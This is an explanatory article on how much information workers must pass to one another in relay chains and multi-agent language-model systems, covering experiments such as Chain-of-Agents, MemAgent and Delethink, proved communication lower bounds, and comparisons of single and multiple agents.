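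The learners estimate the probabilities of three outcomes, whose true values are 70%, 20% and 10%. Each learner sees one outcome, updates her belief and passes it on. A belief is three counts, one for each outcome. Someone who knows nothing starts with (1, 1, 1) and adds one to the count for the outcome she sees. If she sees the first outcome, she has (2, 1, 1) and puts its probability at 2/4, or 50%. If every learner received her predecessor's exact counts, the last would know as much as one person who had seen everything they saw.

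The counts stop at about 20, which gives roughly 8,000 possible beliefs, so identifying one exactly takes 13 bits. With fewer bits, some beliefs change in transmission. The capacity of the channel is the average number of bits that the received belief reveals about the one sent. For each capacity, the researchers computed the channel that distorts beliefs least on average, assuming every belief is equally likely to be sent.

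Below about six bits per handover, learners in the twentieth generation do worse than someone who has seen one outcome and received no message. At about 7.5 bits and above, many chains get worse for a few generations, recover and then stop improving. Above about nine bits, extra capacity makes little difference, and chains with more than ten bits do almost as well as chains with perfect communication.

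Short messages do harm here because learners believe them. At zero bits, the channel nearly always delivers (4, 4, 4), which represents a fairly confident belief that all three outcomes are equally likely. A learner who then sees the first outcome puts its probability at 5/13, or 38%, which is further from the truth than the 50% she would have reached alone. A learner who could ignore a useless message would avoid this. The harm also depends on the true probabilities. When Prystawski and colleagues changed them to 50%, 25% and 25%, even very low capacities helped, because pulling beliefs towards equal probabilities happened to make them more accurate. In another variant, learners preferred to learn from the more successful members of the previous generation, and some progress was possible with about two bits.

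Prystawski and colleagues also prove a general bound. Suppose that one of N equally likely possibilities is true, and that a belief passes through T handovers. A guess based on the last message is then wrong with probability at least

1 − (min(S, G) + 1) / log₂ N.

S is the total number of bits transmitted across all T handovers. G is the number of bits that the first learner's initial belief and everyone's observations reveal about the truth. A chain can therefore fail because its messages are too short or because its members have too little to report.

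The bound on communication can be much tighter for a single chain, because the guess depends only on the last message. Suppose log₂ N is 100 and each of 20 handovers carries ten bits. S is then 200, so the formula allows a perfect guess if the observations are informative enough. But the last message reveals at most ten bits about the truth, so by the same reasoning the guess is wrong at least 89% of the time.

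The thresholds of six and nine bits apply to a task in which 13 bits convey everything a learner knows. A 300-word note can hold far more, and nobody knows where the thresholds lie for a hard puzzle. The model's learners also draw the best possible conclusion from what they see, but people writing notes often don't.

### Faster wheels without better theories

A chain of people can improve something that none of them understands well. Maxime Derex and colleagues showed this in a 2019 experiment, which Relay's organisers cited as related research. The 140 participants, from universities in Lille, France, tried to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track about a metre long. Each of the wheel's four spokes had a movable weight with 12 possible positions, which gives 20,736 settings.

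People worked in chains of five, and each person had five tries before the next took over. In 14 of the chains, newcomers saw only their predecessor's last two settings and the resulting speeds. Two settings take 29 bits to specify, and the speeds take perhaps a dozen more.

Average speed on the final try rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first person in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth, out of a maximum of about 154. After their tries, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The first people in the chains got 4.60 right on average and the last got 4.47. Random guessing among the three possible answers would give 3.3.

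In 14 other chains, people could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters, about ten times as many bits as the settings and speeds. Their wheels improved no faster. A wheel's speed depends on how close its weights are to the axle and on where its centre of mass lies. Only six of the 56 people who inherited a theory got one that covered both factors. Another 32 got a theory that covered only one, and they mostly tried wheels that fitted it. They understood the other factor less well than people who had inherited no theory.

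Olivier Morin, who was not involved in the study, objected in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that an imperfect understanding still counts as understanding. Participants did not move the weights at random, and they avoided changes that made the wheel worse in every respect. Derex and colleagues accept that intelligence plays some part.

Participants also got a score after every try, but Relay's players did not. A participant who had no idea why a setting worked could still see that it was faster than the last one, keep it, and change one weight. Project Euler only confirms a finished answer, so a Relay player couldn't measure whether the previous seven turns had brought the solution closer.

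### Notes written from other notes

People can sometimes pass on rules they have worked out for themselves. In a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, people played unfamiliar video games in chains of eight. Each player had two lives and left a message for the next player. The chains improved almost as fast as individuals with unlimited lives.

Language models did worse in a similar test. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small interactive worlds with hidden rules and wrote a summary of the rules for each in at most 300 characters, or about 360 bits. The weakest model tested reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts with this summary and 0.6% without it, so a note of that length could hold everything an agent needed.

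In the chain, each of eight agents made one attempt and then wrote a 300-character note for the next, using only its own attempt and the note it had received. All six models learned less this way than a single agent that made eight attempts and kept its full history. After eight attempts, the chain had got about as far as the single agent had after four.

Liu then let the agent writing each note read the records of all earlier attempts, but the next agent still received only 300 characters. In the worlds with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. One model's notes contained 47% of a world's rules, up from 24%. Telling agents to record their evidence or keep a structured list had changed little, because some rules become apparent only when an agent can compare several attempts. Relay's players had the earlier notes and code but too little time to read them. Writing each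 note from the full record works only if one worker can read all of it.

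## Language models that read a long text in relay

When a text is too long for any one worker, each can read a stretch of it and pass on a note. An early system of this kind is Chain-of-Agents, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues of Google and Penn State presented in *Chain of Agents* in 2024. A program cuts the text into chunks c₁, c₂ and so on, each short enough for a model with a window of 8,000 tokens. Every worker W gets the question q, its own chunk and the previous worker's message m, and writes an updated message:

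mᵢ = W(mᵢ₋₁, cᵢ, q).

The message m₀ is empty. After the last chunk, a "manager" answers the question using only the final message. This is a hint chain in which no model can look back at the input. The books and film scripts in NarrativeQA, one of the test sets, average about 72,000 words and take about 12 workers to read.

In a blog post of the same name, Zhang and Sun (2025) give the example question "Who is the grandchild of A?" The fact that A's child is B appears in one chunk, and the fact that B's child is C appears in a later one. The worker that reads about B passes the fact on, and any worker whose chunk has nothing useful forwards it unchanged. The worker that reads about C can then complete the answer. If the workers had read their chunks separately and reported directly to the manager, the one that read about C would have had no reason to mention it. Zhang and colleagues tested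 both designs on MuSiQue, whose questions need several facts. With Google's PaLM 2, the separate workers scored 29.4 out of 100 and the chain scored 37.1.

The messages averaged only 11 tokens in one run on HotpotQA, where a typical question needs two facts from Wikipedia. At the information rate of ordinary English, that is under 60 bits.

The gains were measured on older models, all from 2023 or early 2024. On NarrativeQA, PaLM 2 scored 12.0 when it read only the start of the text, 14.2 when a search program picked passages for it, and 25.3 as a chain of workers. The 12.0 is a weak baseline, because the model saw less than a tenth of an average text. Claude 3 Opus scored 6.6 when it read up to 200,000 tokens at once and 24.0 as a chain with 8,000-token windows.

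Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much the chain loses by comparing the final answer with the best message any worker had written. The final answer scored one to four points lower. This comparison detects answers that one worker wrote down and a later one spoiled, but not facts that no worker wrote down.

### The order of reading

The grandchild example works because the text names A's child, B, before B's child, C. If the order were reversed, the worker who reads that B's child is C wouldn't yet know that B matters.

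Reading the chunks from last to first lowered PaLM 2's score on MuSiQue from 37.1 to 29.8. A random order did slightly better than the original order on three of seven test sets and worse on the other four. The best order seems to vary from question to question. When Zhang and colleagues tried five random orders for each HotpotQA question and counted only the best result, the score rose from 53.6 to 75.7. The best of five runs in the original order scored 67.1, so most of the gain came from having five tries, and changing the order added almost nine points. In practice nobody knows which try is best, and a model that had to choose among the five random orders scored 59.2.

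Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Chow-Liu Ordering for Long-Context Reasoning in Chain-of-Agents*, look for a good order for the chunks of text before any reading starts. They use Chow and Liu's 1968 method for approximating the dependencies among many variables with a tree of pairwise links. The best tree has the largest total mutual information across its links, where mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Gupta and colleagues can't measure this reliably for text, so they use the similarity of the chunks' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what each chunk is about.

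Their program compares every pair of chunks and links all the chunks into the tree with the greatest total similarity between linked chunks. It starts from the chunk most similar to the question, then takes that chunk's neighbours in the tree, then their neighbours. In the grandchild example, it would probably start with the chunk about A's child and soon reach the one about B's child, since both mention B. The order of the two chunks in the text would not affect this.

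Each chunk and each message could be up to 8,000 tokens long. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about books.

| Model | Original order | Most similar to the question first | Chow–Liu order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.2 | 67.4 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 85.1 |

The Chow–Liu order also came first on two other test sets. Gupta and colleagues report an average relative gain of 10.7% over the original order on the multiple-choice questions, but most of that comes from Qwen3, the weakest model. When they measured similarity by shared words instead of embeddings, GPT-4.1 mini did better with the simpler ranking, 75.0 to 73.9. The size of the gains is also uncertain. GPT-4.1 mini scored 65.2 with the original order in one comparison and 73.3 in another, a difference larger than any gain in the table,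 even though the original order doesn't depend on any similarity measure.

### A fixed note for 3.5 million tokens

Chain-of-Agents uses existing models without further training. *MemAgent* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model for the task. The model reads 5,000 tokens at a time and after each chunk overwrites a note of at most 1,024 tokens, which holds about 5,000 bits of ordinary prose. It was trained by reinforcement learning, with equal credit given to every note that led to a correct final answer. The training texts were no longer than 60,000 tokens.

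The main test hides the Wikipedia articles needed to answer a HotpotQA question among other articles, sometimes thousands of them. A model with 14 billion parameters answered 80% of the questions correctly at 7,000 tokens, 76% at 896,000 and 71% at 3.5 million, where it had to rewrite its note about 700 times. Each length had only 128 questions, so the drop from 80% to 71% is a difference of 12 questions. The model it was built from, which read the text directly, fell from 75% at 7,000 tokens to 2% at 896,000, but most of the longer text did not fit in its context window.

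### A brother who appears too early

Yu and colleagues trace several failures in detail. In one, the task was to name the younger brother of a guest star in "The Hard Easy", an episode of the cartoon *Adventure Time*, and the correct answer was Bill Murray.

| Chunk | What the text mentions | What a safe note must hold | What the model's note held |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–142 | Nothing about the episode | Everyone so far who has a younger brother, with the brother's name | The racing driver Martin Truex Jr. and his younger brother Ryan, among other things |
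| 143 | Brian Doyle-Murray is Bill Murray's older brother | The same list, with this pair added | Still the Truex brothers, but not Bill Murray |
| 144–214 | Nothing about the episode | The list, with any new pairs | The same |
| 215 | The guest stars were Brian Doyle-Murray and Jonathan Katz | Bill Murray | The guest stars' names, and Ryan Truex as the only known younger brother |

Nothing before chunk 215 shows whose brother will matter, so the note has to keep every pair of person and brother to be certain of including the right one. At roughly ten tokens a pair, the note has room for about 100 pairs. If the article about the episode had come first, the two guest stars' names would have been enough.

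At chunk 143 the model left out the Murray brothers and wrote that they were not directly relevant. It had kept the Truex brothers, who were no more relevant at that point, so lack of space may not have been the reason.

In another case the model kept too much. It had to find the headquarters of the company that had employed Sachin Warrier, a singer and former software engineer. By chunk 60 its note was filling up with the headquarters of pizza chains and car-parts makers. In chunk 289 the model read that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai. It added this at the end of its next note, where the length limit cut it off mid-sentence. Later it shortened the note and wrongly placed Tata in Faridabad. By the time the model read in chunk 433 that Warrier had worked for Tata, the note gave Faridabad instead of Mumbai.

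Several later systems try to improve the notes. *InfoMem* (2026) points out that a reward for the right answer is the same whether the note is cluttered or lean, and argues for rewarding the usefulness of the final note directly. That might have helped in the Tata case. The model in *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) writes a plan for reading the next chunk along with its note. *MemDuet* (2026) compares many chunks with the current note at once to find those that should change it, and rechecks the later chunks after each change. This would not recover the article about Doyle-Murray, which came 72 chunks before the one that made it relevant.

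MemAgent reads the text only once, which *Realize What Matters* (2026) identifies as a limitation. In *MemReread*, Ji, Weng and colleagues (2026) let a model reread the text up to three times, each time with a more specific question. In the example, the second question could be who Brian Doyle-Murray's younger brother is. On another set of questions that need several facts, with texts from 8,000 to a million tokens, a 4-billion-parameter model using MemReread averaged 58.4%, against 44.6% for MemAgent at the same size. The two systems also differ in training, so rereading may not explain the whole gap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that read the texts directly, averaged 56.8% but fell to 25.8% at a million tokens.

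### Little to remember, or good notes?

At the information rate of ordinary prose, a text of 3.5 million tokens contains about 17 million bits, and MemAgent's 1,024-token note contains about 5,000. The note is enough because every worker is given the question before it starts reading, and most of the text makes no difference to the answer. If the question came only after the last chunk, a note of this length would be far too short.

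Most of the benchmark tasks need very little working state. In one test, the model has to find a seven-digit number (24 bits) or a 36-character code (128 bits) in a long text. The 14-billion-parameter version of MemAgent succeeded 98% of the time at 512,000 tokens. Yu and colleagues also tried notes four times as long, with shorter chunks to make room for them. The average score on five sets of questions fell from 51.0 to 48.5, so the length of the note was not limiting the model's performance.

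A comparison with search supports the same conclusion. Yu and colleagues had a program pick the eight articles most similar to the question, about 1,100 tokens in all, and gave them to the model, which had no special training. When the full text was 448,000 tokens long, the model answered 77% of the questions, compared with 80% for MemAgent. At 3.5 million tokens the gap was wider, 65% to 71%.

Training still matters, because without it the same model, with notes of the same size, got much worse on long texts. But the model seems to learn which few facts to keep, and the tests don't show that it can fit an unusual amount of information into a note. In the one success that Yu and colleagues trace, both of the facts the model needed were in the same chunk, so the earlier notes didn't have to carry either one.

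### Thinking in short stretches

A model can also use a fixed-size note to carry on its own reasoning. Reasoning models write long trains of thought before they answer, and each new token normally depends on everything written so far. *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called Delethink, which has a model think for 8,000 tokens and then deletes all but the last 4,000. The model continues from the problem, the first hundred tokens of its original reasoning and this tail, which holds about 20,000 bits of ordinary prose.

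They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to think for up to 24,000 tokens in this way. On competition mathematics, it matched or beat a model trained to think for just as long with its full history. When both continued beyond 24,000 tokens, the model with the full history stopped improving, while the Delethink model kept improving up to 128,000. After further training with a limit of 96,000 tokens, the Delethink model solved 49% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, in solutions averaging 36,000 tokens, or about eight stretches. The researchers estimated that training with an average of 94,000 tokens of thought would take 7 months on one H100 chip, compared with 27 months for the ordinary method.

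Shrinking the tail from 7,000 tokens to 1,000 made almost no difference for a family of small models that had no Delethink training. Qwen3-30B, a larger model, did better with longer tails in mathematics and programming. Stretches of 2,000 tokens were usually too short, and the small models often failed to finish.

Aghajohari and colleagues suggest that human reasoning, which models learn from, may already carry the necessary results forward in writing. They think such a method could never work for finding facts in a long text, but MemAgent shows that it can if the question is known in advance. A model working through a problem can still work out a lost result again because the problem stays in view, as workers in a hint chain can, whereas MemAgent cannot recover a fact from a chunk it has already passed.

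To find tasks where the method fails, Aghajohari and colleagues tried crosswords with two larger models that had no Delethink training. On 7 × 7 grids the models performed about as well as with their full history, but on 14 × 14 grids they did worse. The researchers suggest that the grid and its entries can become too large for the tail, but a completed 14 × 14 grid has at most 196 letters, or under 1,000 bits, and would fit in the tail many times over. A more likely explanation is that the tail contains only the most recent reasoning, which may not include entries solved much earlier. Training might teach a model to copy out the grid before each cut, but the researchers didn't test this on crosswords.

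Later work found a similar weakness. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports that Delethink loses accuracy on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, because the tail no longer contains the goal squares or the coordinate system the model had chosen, though both would fit in a few lines. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) reports that its own method beat an untrained version of Delethink at every length of thought, and suggests that a short tail of the latest reasoning is often not enough to help a stuck model make progress. But in the Sokoban paper's tests, Reasoning Cache fell well behind on Futoshiki, a number puzzle, and the paper notes that the method works poorly when a single attempt grows too long. The paper's own model, which learns to write summaries partway through an attempt, came first or second in nearly every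 test.

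## Proved limits on how much language-model agents must communicate

Tests like these show how well a particular model writes its notes. Unlike a lower bound, they can't rule out that a better model would manage with shorter ones. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, prove lower bounds for groups of language-model agents on three simple tasks. The basic cut bound puts no limit on how long each side computes, but their framework also counts the steps agents spend thinking.

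### Agents that send one token at a time

In this model, w agents each receive an equal share of an N-token input, and none can see another's share. At each step, an agent adds one token to its context, either the next token of its own reasoning or a token from another agent. It can send a token to one agent or broadcast it to all, but it can receive only one token at a time. One agent, the manager, gives the final answer. The vocabulary may grow with the input, so that one token can name any item in the input.

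Rizvi-Martel and colleagues measure three quantities. Depth is the longest sequence of steps that must happen one after another, which roughly corresponds to waiting time. Size is the total number of steps across all agents. The communication budget is the number of steps at which an agent sends something, with a broadcast counted once.

All the agents are copies of one transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer processes text in layers, and each layer has several attention heads, which fetch information from other positions in the text. In this simplified version, each head fetches from exactly one position. The number of layers and heads stays fixed as the input grows. The agents must answer correctly on every possible input.

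Two results hold for any task. First, a single agent can do all the agents' work in turn, so splitting a task never reduces the total work by more than a constant factor. At best, w agents cut the waiting time to about 1/w of a single agent's. Second, if a fixed number of messages is enough for any input length and any number of agents, one agent could answer in a fixed number of steps. Large reductions in time therefore require the number of messages to grow with the input length or the number of agents. Both results assume that the single agent has room for the whole input, and lack of room is often the reason for using several agents.

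### Finding one stored fact

Suppose three agents hold two number-letter pairs each. The first has 4:C and 8:A, the second has 6:E and 1:H, and the third has 7:D and 2:X. All three know that the question is which letter goes with 7. The third agent finds the pair and sends D to the manager.

One message and a fixed number of steps are enough, however many pairs there are, because an attention head can compare the question with all of an agent's pairs at once. Adding agents lets the system hold more pairs but doesn't make it faster.

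The count of one message assumes that agents who find nothing stay silent. In the experiments every agent replied, so the manager had more to read as the number of agents grew. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a manager with a context window of W tokens can read m-token reports from at most W/m agents, unless intermediate agents combine the reports first.

The small amount of communication needed for recall also depends on every agent knowing the question. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, gave one agent a table of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries and told another which entry mattered. With 64 tokens for messages, two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the second agent could send its question first. When the first agent had to send the table before it knew the question, they got 74 right. A more compact code closed the gap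 because it fit a 64-entry table into the 64 tokens. A coded table of 1,024 entries fit in 256 tokens, but the model that received it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It got all 25 right after Chu and Shen let it reason eight times as long.

### Keeping track of a changing state

The second task is to track a state through a long series of changes. The simplest case is parity, or whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Suppose four agents hold 11, 10, 01 and 00, the consecutive parts of the string 11100100. Each computes the parity of its own part, which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, where 1 means odd. The first agent sends its 0 to the second, which combines it with its own 1 and gets 1. At the same time, the third sends its 1 to the fourth, which combines it with its own 0 and also gets 1. The second then sends its result to the fourth, which combines 1 and 1 into 0,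 so the number of ones is even.

The same tree works for the shuffles of five objects in Barrington's chain. Each worker in the chain has to wait for the previous worker's note, but each agent in the tree works out what its own stretch of shuffles does to all five objects without knowing how they were arranged beforehand. The result fits in seven bits.

With N bits and w agents, the waiting time is about N/w + log w steps, and the agents send about w messages. Ignoring constant factors, 1,000 agents need roughly 1,010 steps for a million bits, compared with a million steps for one agent.

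The lower bound on messages holds because changing any single bit changes the answer, so every agent other than the manager has to report. The bound on time relies on a 2025 theorem by Amiri and colleagues that a transformer of this kind can determine parity only by writing out reasoning about as long as the input. Since a single agent can imitate the whole group, the group's total work must also be about N steps, and at least one agent must take about N/w of them. The time bound comes from a weakness of transformers. Agents with unlimited computing power would find the parity of their shares at once but would still have to send the messages.

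Voting is no substitute for combining partial results. If every agent sees the whole string but reasons for only about log N steps before voting, the number of voters needed to always compute parity correctly grows almost exponentially with N.

### Following links from one fact to the next

In the third task, the agents must follow a chain of k links. Suppose the question is who the friend of b's boss is. One agent has the fact that b's boss is a, and another has the fact that a's friend is c. The manager broadcasts a request for b's boss and receives the answer a, then requests a's friend and receives the answer c. Each link takes one request and one answer, so the number of messages and the waiting time both grow in proportion to k.

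More agents can store more facts, but in the worst case they don't reduce the number of steps needed. To prove this, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues split the links between two agents so that each holds every other link. They then use an older theorem about a list of k shuffles of five objects. If two people each hold every other shuffle, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to k to find the combined effect. A token carries only about log(N + k) bits, so the agents need at least about k/log(N + k) steps.

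If one person held the first half of the same list and the other the second half, a single seven-bit message would be enough. How much they must communicate therefore depends on both the question and how the data are divided.

| Task | Waiting time | Messages | What more agents add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one fact | Fixed | Fixed | Room for more facts |
| Track a state | About N/w + log w | About w | Room and speed |
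| Follow k links | About k | About k | Room for more facts |

### How real models followed the protocols

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues programmed these ways of communicating and ran them using two Llama models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The baseline was a vote among eight agents that each saw the whole input.

For recall, the agents had to find one sentence in texts of 10,000 to 100,000 words. The test covered eleven text lengths and eleven positions of the sentence, with ten runs for each of the 121 combinations. The voters failed at least once in 14 combinations. A version of Chain-of-Agents that gave each worker 2,000 words failed in two.

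On parity, with strings of 16 to 512 bits, the tree consistently did best, and its lead grew as the strings got longer. The number of tokens the models wrote one after another fell as communication increased, much as the formula predicts. With very many agents, that number rose again slightly because every agent used tokens to repeat the question and explain the procedure.

The proofs assume that agents make no mistakes, but in a parity tree one wrong bit makes the final answer wrong unless another error cancels it. If M calls each go wrong independently with probability ε, the final answer is wrong with probability

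(1 − (1 − 2ε)^M) / 2.

Combining 1,024 bits four at a time takes 341 calls. With one mistake in every 1,000 calls, the answer is wrong 25% of the time. Combining them in pairs takes 1,023 calls, and at the same error rate the answer is wrong 44% of the time. Smaller pieces help only if they make each call reliable enough to offset the extra calls.

A test with five balls in five bins provides less evidence about the tree. Under the printed instructions, each worker starts from the positions the previous worker left, so this test ran more like a chain.

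For linked facts, the manager's step-by-step questions generally worked better than voting, especially with 500 facts and many links. With four links, voting sometimes did better, perhaps because each round of questions added another chance of error. Waiting time rose with the number of links, as predicted.

In these experiments, ordinary models carried out the protocols using roughly the predicted resources. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues left out reasoning models, which tend to use their own strategy and much of whose reasoning is hidden, so the accuracy comparisons may not hold for current systems.

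### The same limit between the layers of one model

Following two links is also hard for a single transformer layer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) uses the example of asking when Frédéric Chopin's father was born. The prompt states who the father was and, separately, when that man was born. Answering requires composing two functions, "father of" and "birthday of". In general, the model has to find f(g(x)) when the prompt lists all the values of f and g.

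In the proof, Faye knows f, Grace knows g, and Xavier has to give f(g(x)). Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Even if Grace tells him g(x), he needs one entry from Faye's list of f's values, and Faye doesn't know which one. With n possible inputs and n possible outputs, she has to send the whole list, which takes n log₂ n bits.

In a single attention layer, the position that must produce the answer receives very little of Faye's list. Each head computes d sums over her part of the prompt and one more number for scaling. With H heads and p bits per number, her part contributes H(d + 1)p bits. If this is less than n log₂ n, the layer must fail on some prompts.

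A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number has a capacity of 66,048 bits, which runs out at about 5,300 names. With 10,000 names and randomly chosen functions, the layer gets at least 17% of questions wrong.

Real models have dozens of layers. One layer can find the name of Chopin's father, and a later one can use it to look up his birthday. Layers play the same role as rounds of messages between agents. A model can also write down the father's name and then read it back.

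*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the argument to several layers. It proves that an L-layer transformer cannot compose a particular sequence of L functions in one pass if its layers are narrow enough relative to the prompt length.

*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to hybrid models, which replace many ordinary attention layers with linear ones that need less computation. In ordinary attention, each token has direct access to all earlier tokens. A linear layer instead passes a fixed-size running summary from token to token, like the note in a hint chain. With the dimensions above, this summary would hold about 8.5 million bits.

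For L functions, L + 1 ordinary layers are enough. Ye and colleagues prove that L − 1 ordinary layers are not enough, even with 2^(3L²) linear layers after each one. For example, when L is 2, three ordinary layers succeed, while one ordinary layer followed by 4,096 linear layers fails.

But this holds only for extremely long prompts. With the same dimensions and L = 2, the theorem applies only once the number of tokens in the prompt has almost 5,000 digits. It describes what happens as prompts grow without limit and gives no bound for any hybrid model in use. Ye and colleagues call the task theoretical. The limits also depend on the form of attention. In *Poly-attention* (2026), a single head with a more complex form of attention can compose any fixed number of functions.

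### One agent who can see everything

If every agent could read the whole input, splitting the work would seem to have no advantage in information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base an argument for single agents on the data-processing inequality. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that other agents write from C. Then

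I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I stands for mutual information. Processing C into M cannot add information about Y. Anyone who has C could also write M and then answer exactly as the reader of M would, so the best possible answer from C is at least as good.

Like the cut bound, the inequality measures information, not the computation needed to extract an answer from it, such as factoring a large number. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) makes the same distinction. When all agents have the same evidence, their messages can't add information, but a limited model can still gain from further computation, and exchanging messages is one way to do it. Only experiments can show whether it works better than other ways.

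Tran and Kiela therefore compared designs with equal budgets of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps and workers pass their results forward. In debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other. The table gives the average percentage correct for four models on two sets of questions that require several facts.

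| Thinking tokens | One agent | Sequential | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

The single agent led at every budget except the smallest, which Tran and Kiela consider too small for useful reasoning. But debate came close at the larger budgets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with debate on the harder questions, by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens. This comparison may be unfair to the single agent, because Gemini models running in a single call tended to stop thinking well before using up their budget.

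Many reported gains from teamwork disappear when a single model may try more than once. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons where several agents beat a single ordinary answer and the study also reported a baseline of repeated answers. In 53 of them, the agents did no better than that baseline. In one study, single answers were right 67.0% of the time and debates among five agents 71.5%, but a vote on the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time.

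### When several agents still win

The inequality assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Tran and Kiela tested what happens when it doesn't by corrupting the text a model received. When they masked 30% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single agent still did better. At 70%, the sequential design did better. Adding irrelevant sentences never put the sequential design ahead.

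Long contexts can have a similar effect without deliberate corruption. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, model a task whose steps become less reliable as the context fills up. Splitting the task gives each agent a fresh context but loses something at every handoff, so it helps when the errors avoided outweigh that loss.

They illustrate this with a ledger in which each transaction adds 400 tokens. A single agent's chance of error per step rises from about 1% at the start to 19% at the hundredth transaction, and each handoff between agents fails about 2% of the time. For ten transactions, a single agent succeeds 84% of the time, and two agents who handle five each succeed 85% of the time. For a hundred transactions, a single agent almost never succeeds, while twenty agents succeed about 16% of the time.

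Anchan and Sen then measured both kinds of loss for one model on a real ledger task. They predicted that a system split into five-step agents would start to do better at a depth of ten steps. It did do better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate stayed within nine percentage points of the prediction. They did not test depths below 20 steps, so the predicted crossing point is unconfirmed.

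Agents can also win when each has evidence the others lack, or when they can consult the source again. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) proves that in a closed debate, where each round uses only the previous round's statements, information about the evidence cannot increase. It can increase if agents consult the source again.

Agents with different evidence can still fail if their messages leave out the useful part. Chu and Shen describe an order in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer wanted and another knows which was delivered. If each reports only the probability that they match, both always say 50%. In a fuller version of the task, reporting such probabilities produced 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the specifications produced 60. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debate among agents with different evidence, the agents did worse than random guessing among the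 four possible answers.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) show in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* how much the content of messages can matter when their length is fixed. Suppose two providers each have one free slot out of 100, numbered 00 to 99, and a coordinator must find out whether the slots match. Each provider's agent may report one digit of its slot number. If both report the first digit and the digits agree, ten slots remain possible, and the coordinator may need to check the records ten times. If one reports the first digit and the other the second, only one slot can match, and two checks are enough.

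### Tasks with no known bound

These proofs cover the worst case and require a correct answer every time. If one agent happens to hold several linked facts, it can connect them without any messages, and a task that tolerates occasional mistakes may need fewer bits. The proofs also need an exact definition of the task. *Silo-Bench* (2026) can sort its test problems into three levels by the minimum communication they require because each problem is a known function of the data, but nobody has such a function for reviewing a contract or planning a research project.

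For tasks like these, researchers can only try different message lengths. *TeamGym* (2026) did so with GPT-5.5 on 29 problems based on legal cases. The success rate rose from 55.3% with messages of up to 32 tokens to 78.6% with up to 128, and didn't rise further with 256. This suggests a practical message length for that model and those problems, but it doesn't prove that 32 tokens are too few, because a better way of writing the messages might fit the important facts into that length, as the compact code did for Chu and Shen's tables.

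## Recursive models and agent teams that share files

A better code can fit more facts into a message, but most current systems instead keep the data where every worker can reach it. A message then only has to give the data's location, as Ought's pointers did. The workers are now language models that can write programs to search the stored data.

### A text held in a variable

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) load the user's whole text into a variable in a Python session. The root model, which has to answer, starts with only the text's length, a short sample from the beginning and instructions for reaching the rest. It writes code, the session runs it, and the root receives the first part of the printed output. The code can also call a language model on any piece of the text, so a loop can send a thousand pieces to a thousand fresh copies of the model.

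The replies go into variables, and the root can write more code to combine them without reading them. It also puts its final answer in a variable, and the session returns the contents, even if they are longer than the root could write out itself. An ordinary agent with a search tool copies each passage it finds into its own context, which eventually fills up.

The root can still read only a limited amount. If each turn adds 2,000 tokens to its history, a root running on GPT-5, with a 272,000-token window, can take at most 136 turns, but it can start any number of calls in each turn.

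### Looking for a pageant winner in 1,000 documents

In one run, GPT-5 had 1,000 documents to search, 8.3 million tokens in all. The task was to find who won the beauty pageant in the thirteenth year of a town festival named after a vegetable stew. The question did not name the stew or the town.

GPT-5 first wrote a program that searched for nine terms, including "festival", "beauty pageant" and "dinengdeng", a stew from the northern Philippines. The program printed up to five matches for each term, with 400 characters on either side, and ran in a sixth of a second. One match looked promising, so GPT-5 sent that document to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, which named Maria Dalmacio as the winner. GPT-5 then made two more calls. The first was for the year, the anniversary, the pageant and the winner's full name, and returned a single line of 57 characters. The second shortened the name. The answer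 was correct, and the run cost 7.9 cents.

No worker read more than a small part of the collection. That was enough because GPT-5 had learned about Philippine food in training and could guess that the stew was dinengdeng. A worker without that knowledge would have had to search for broader terms and read many more matches.

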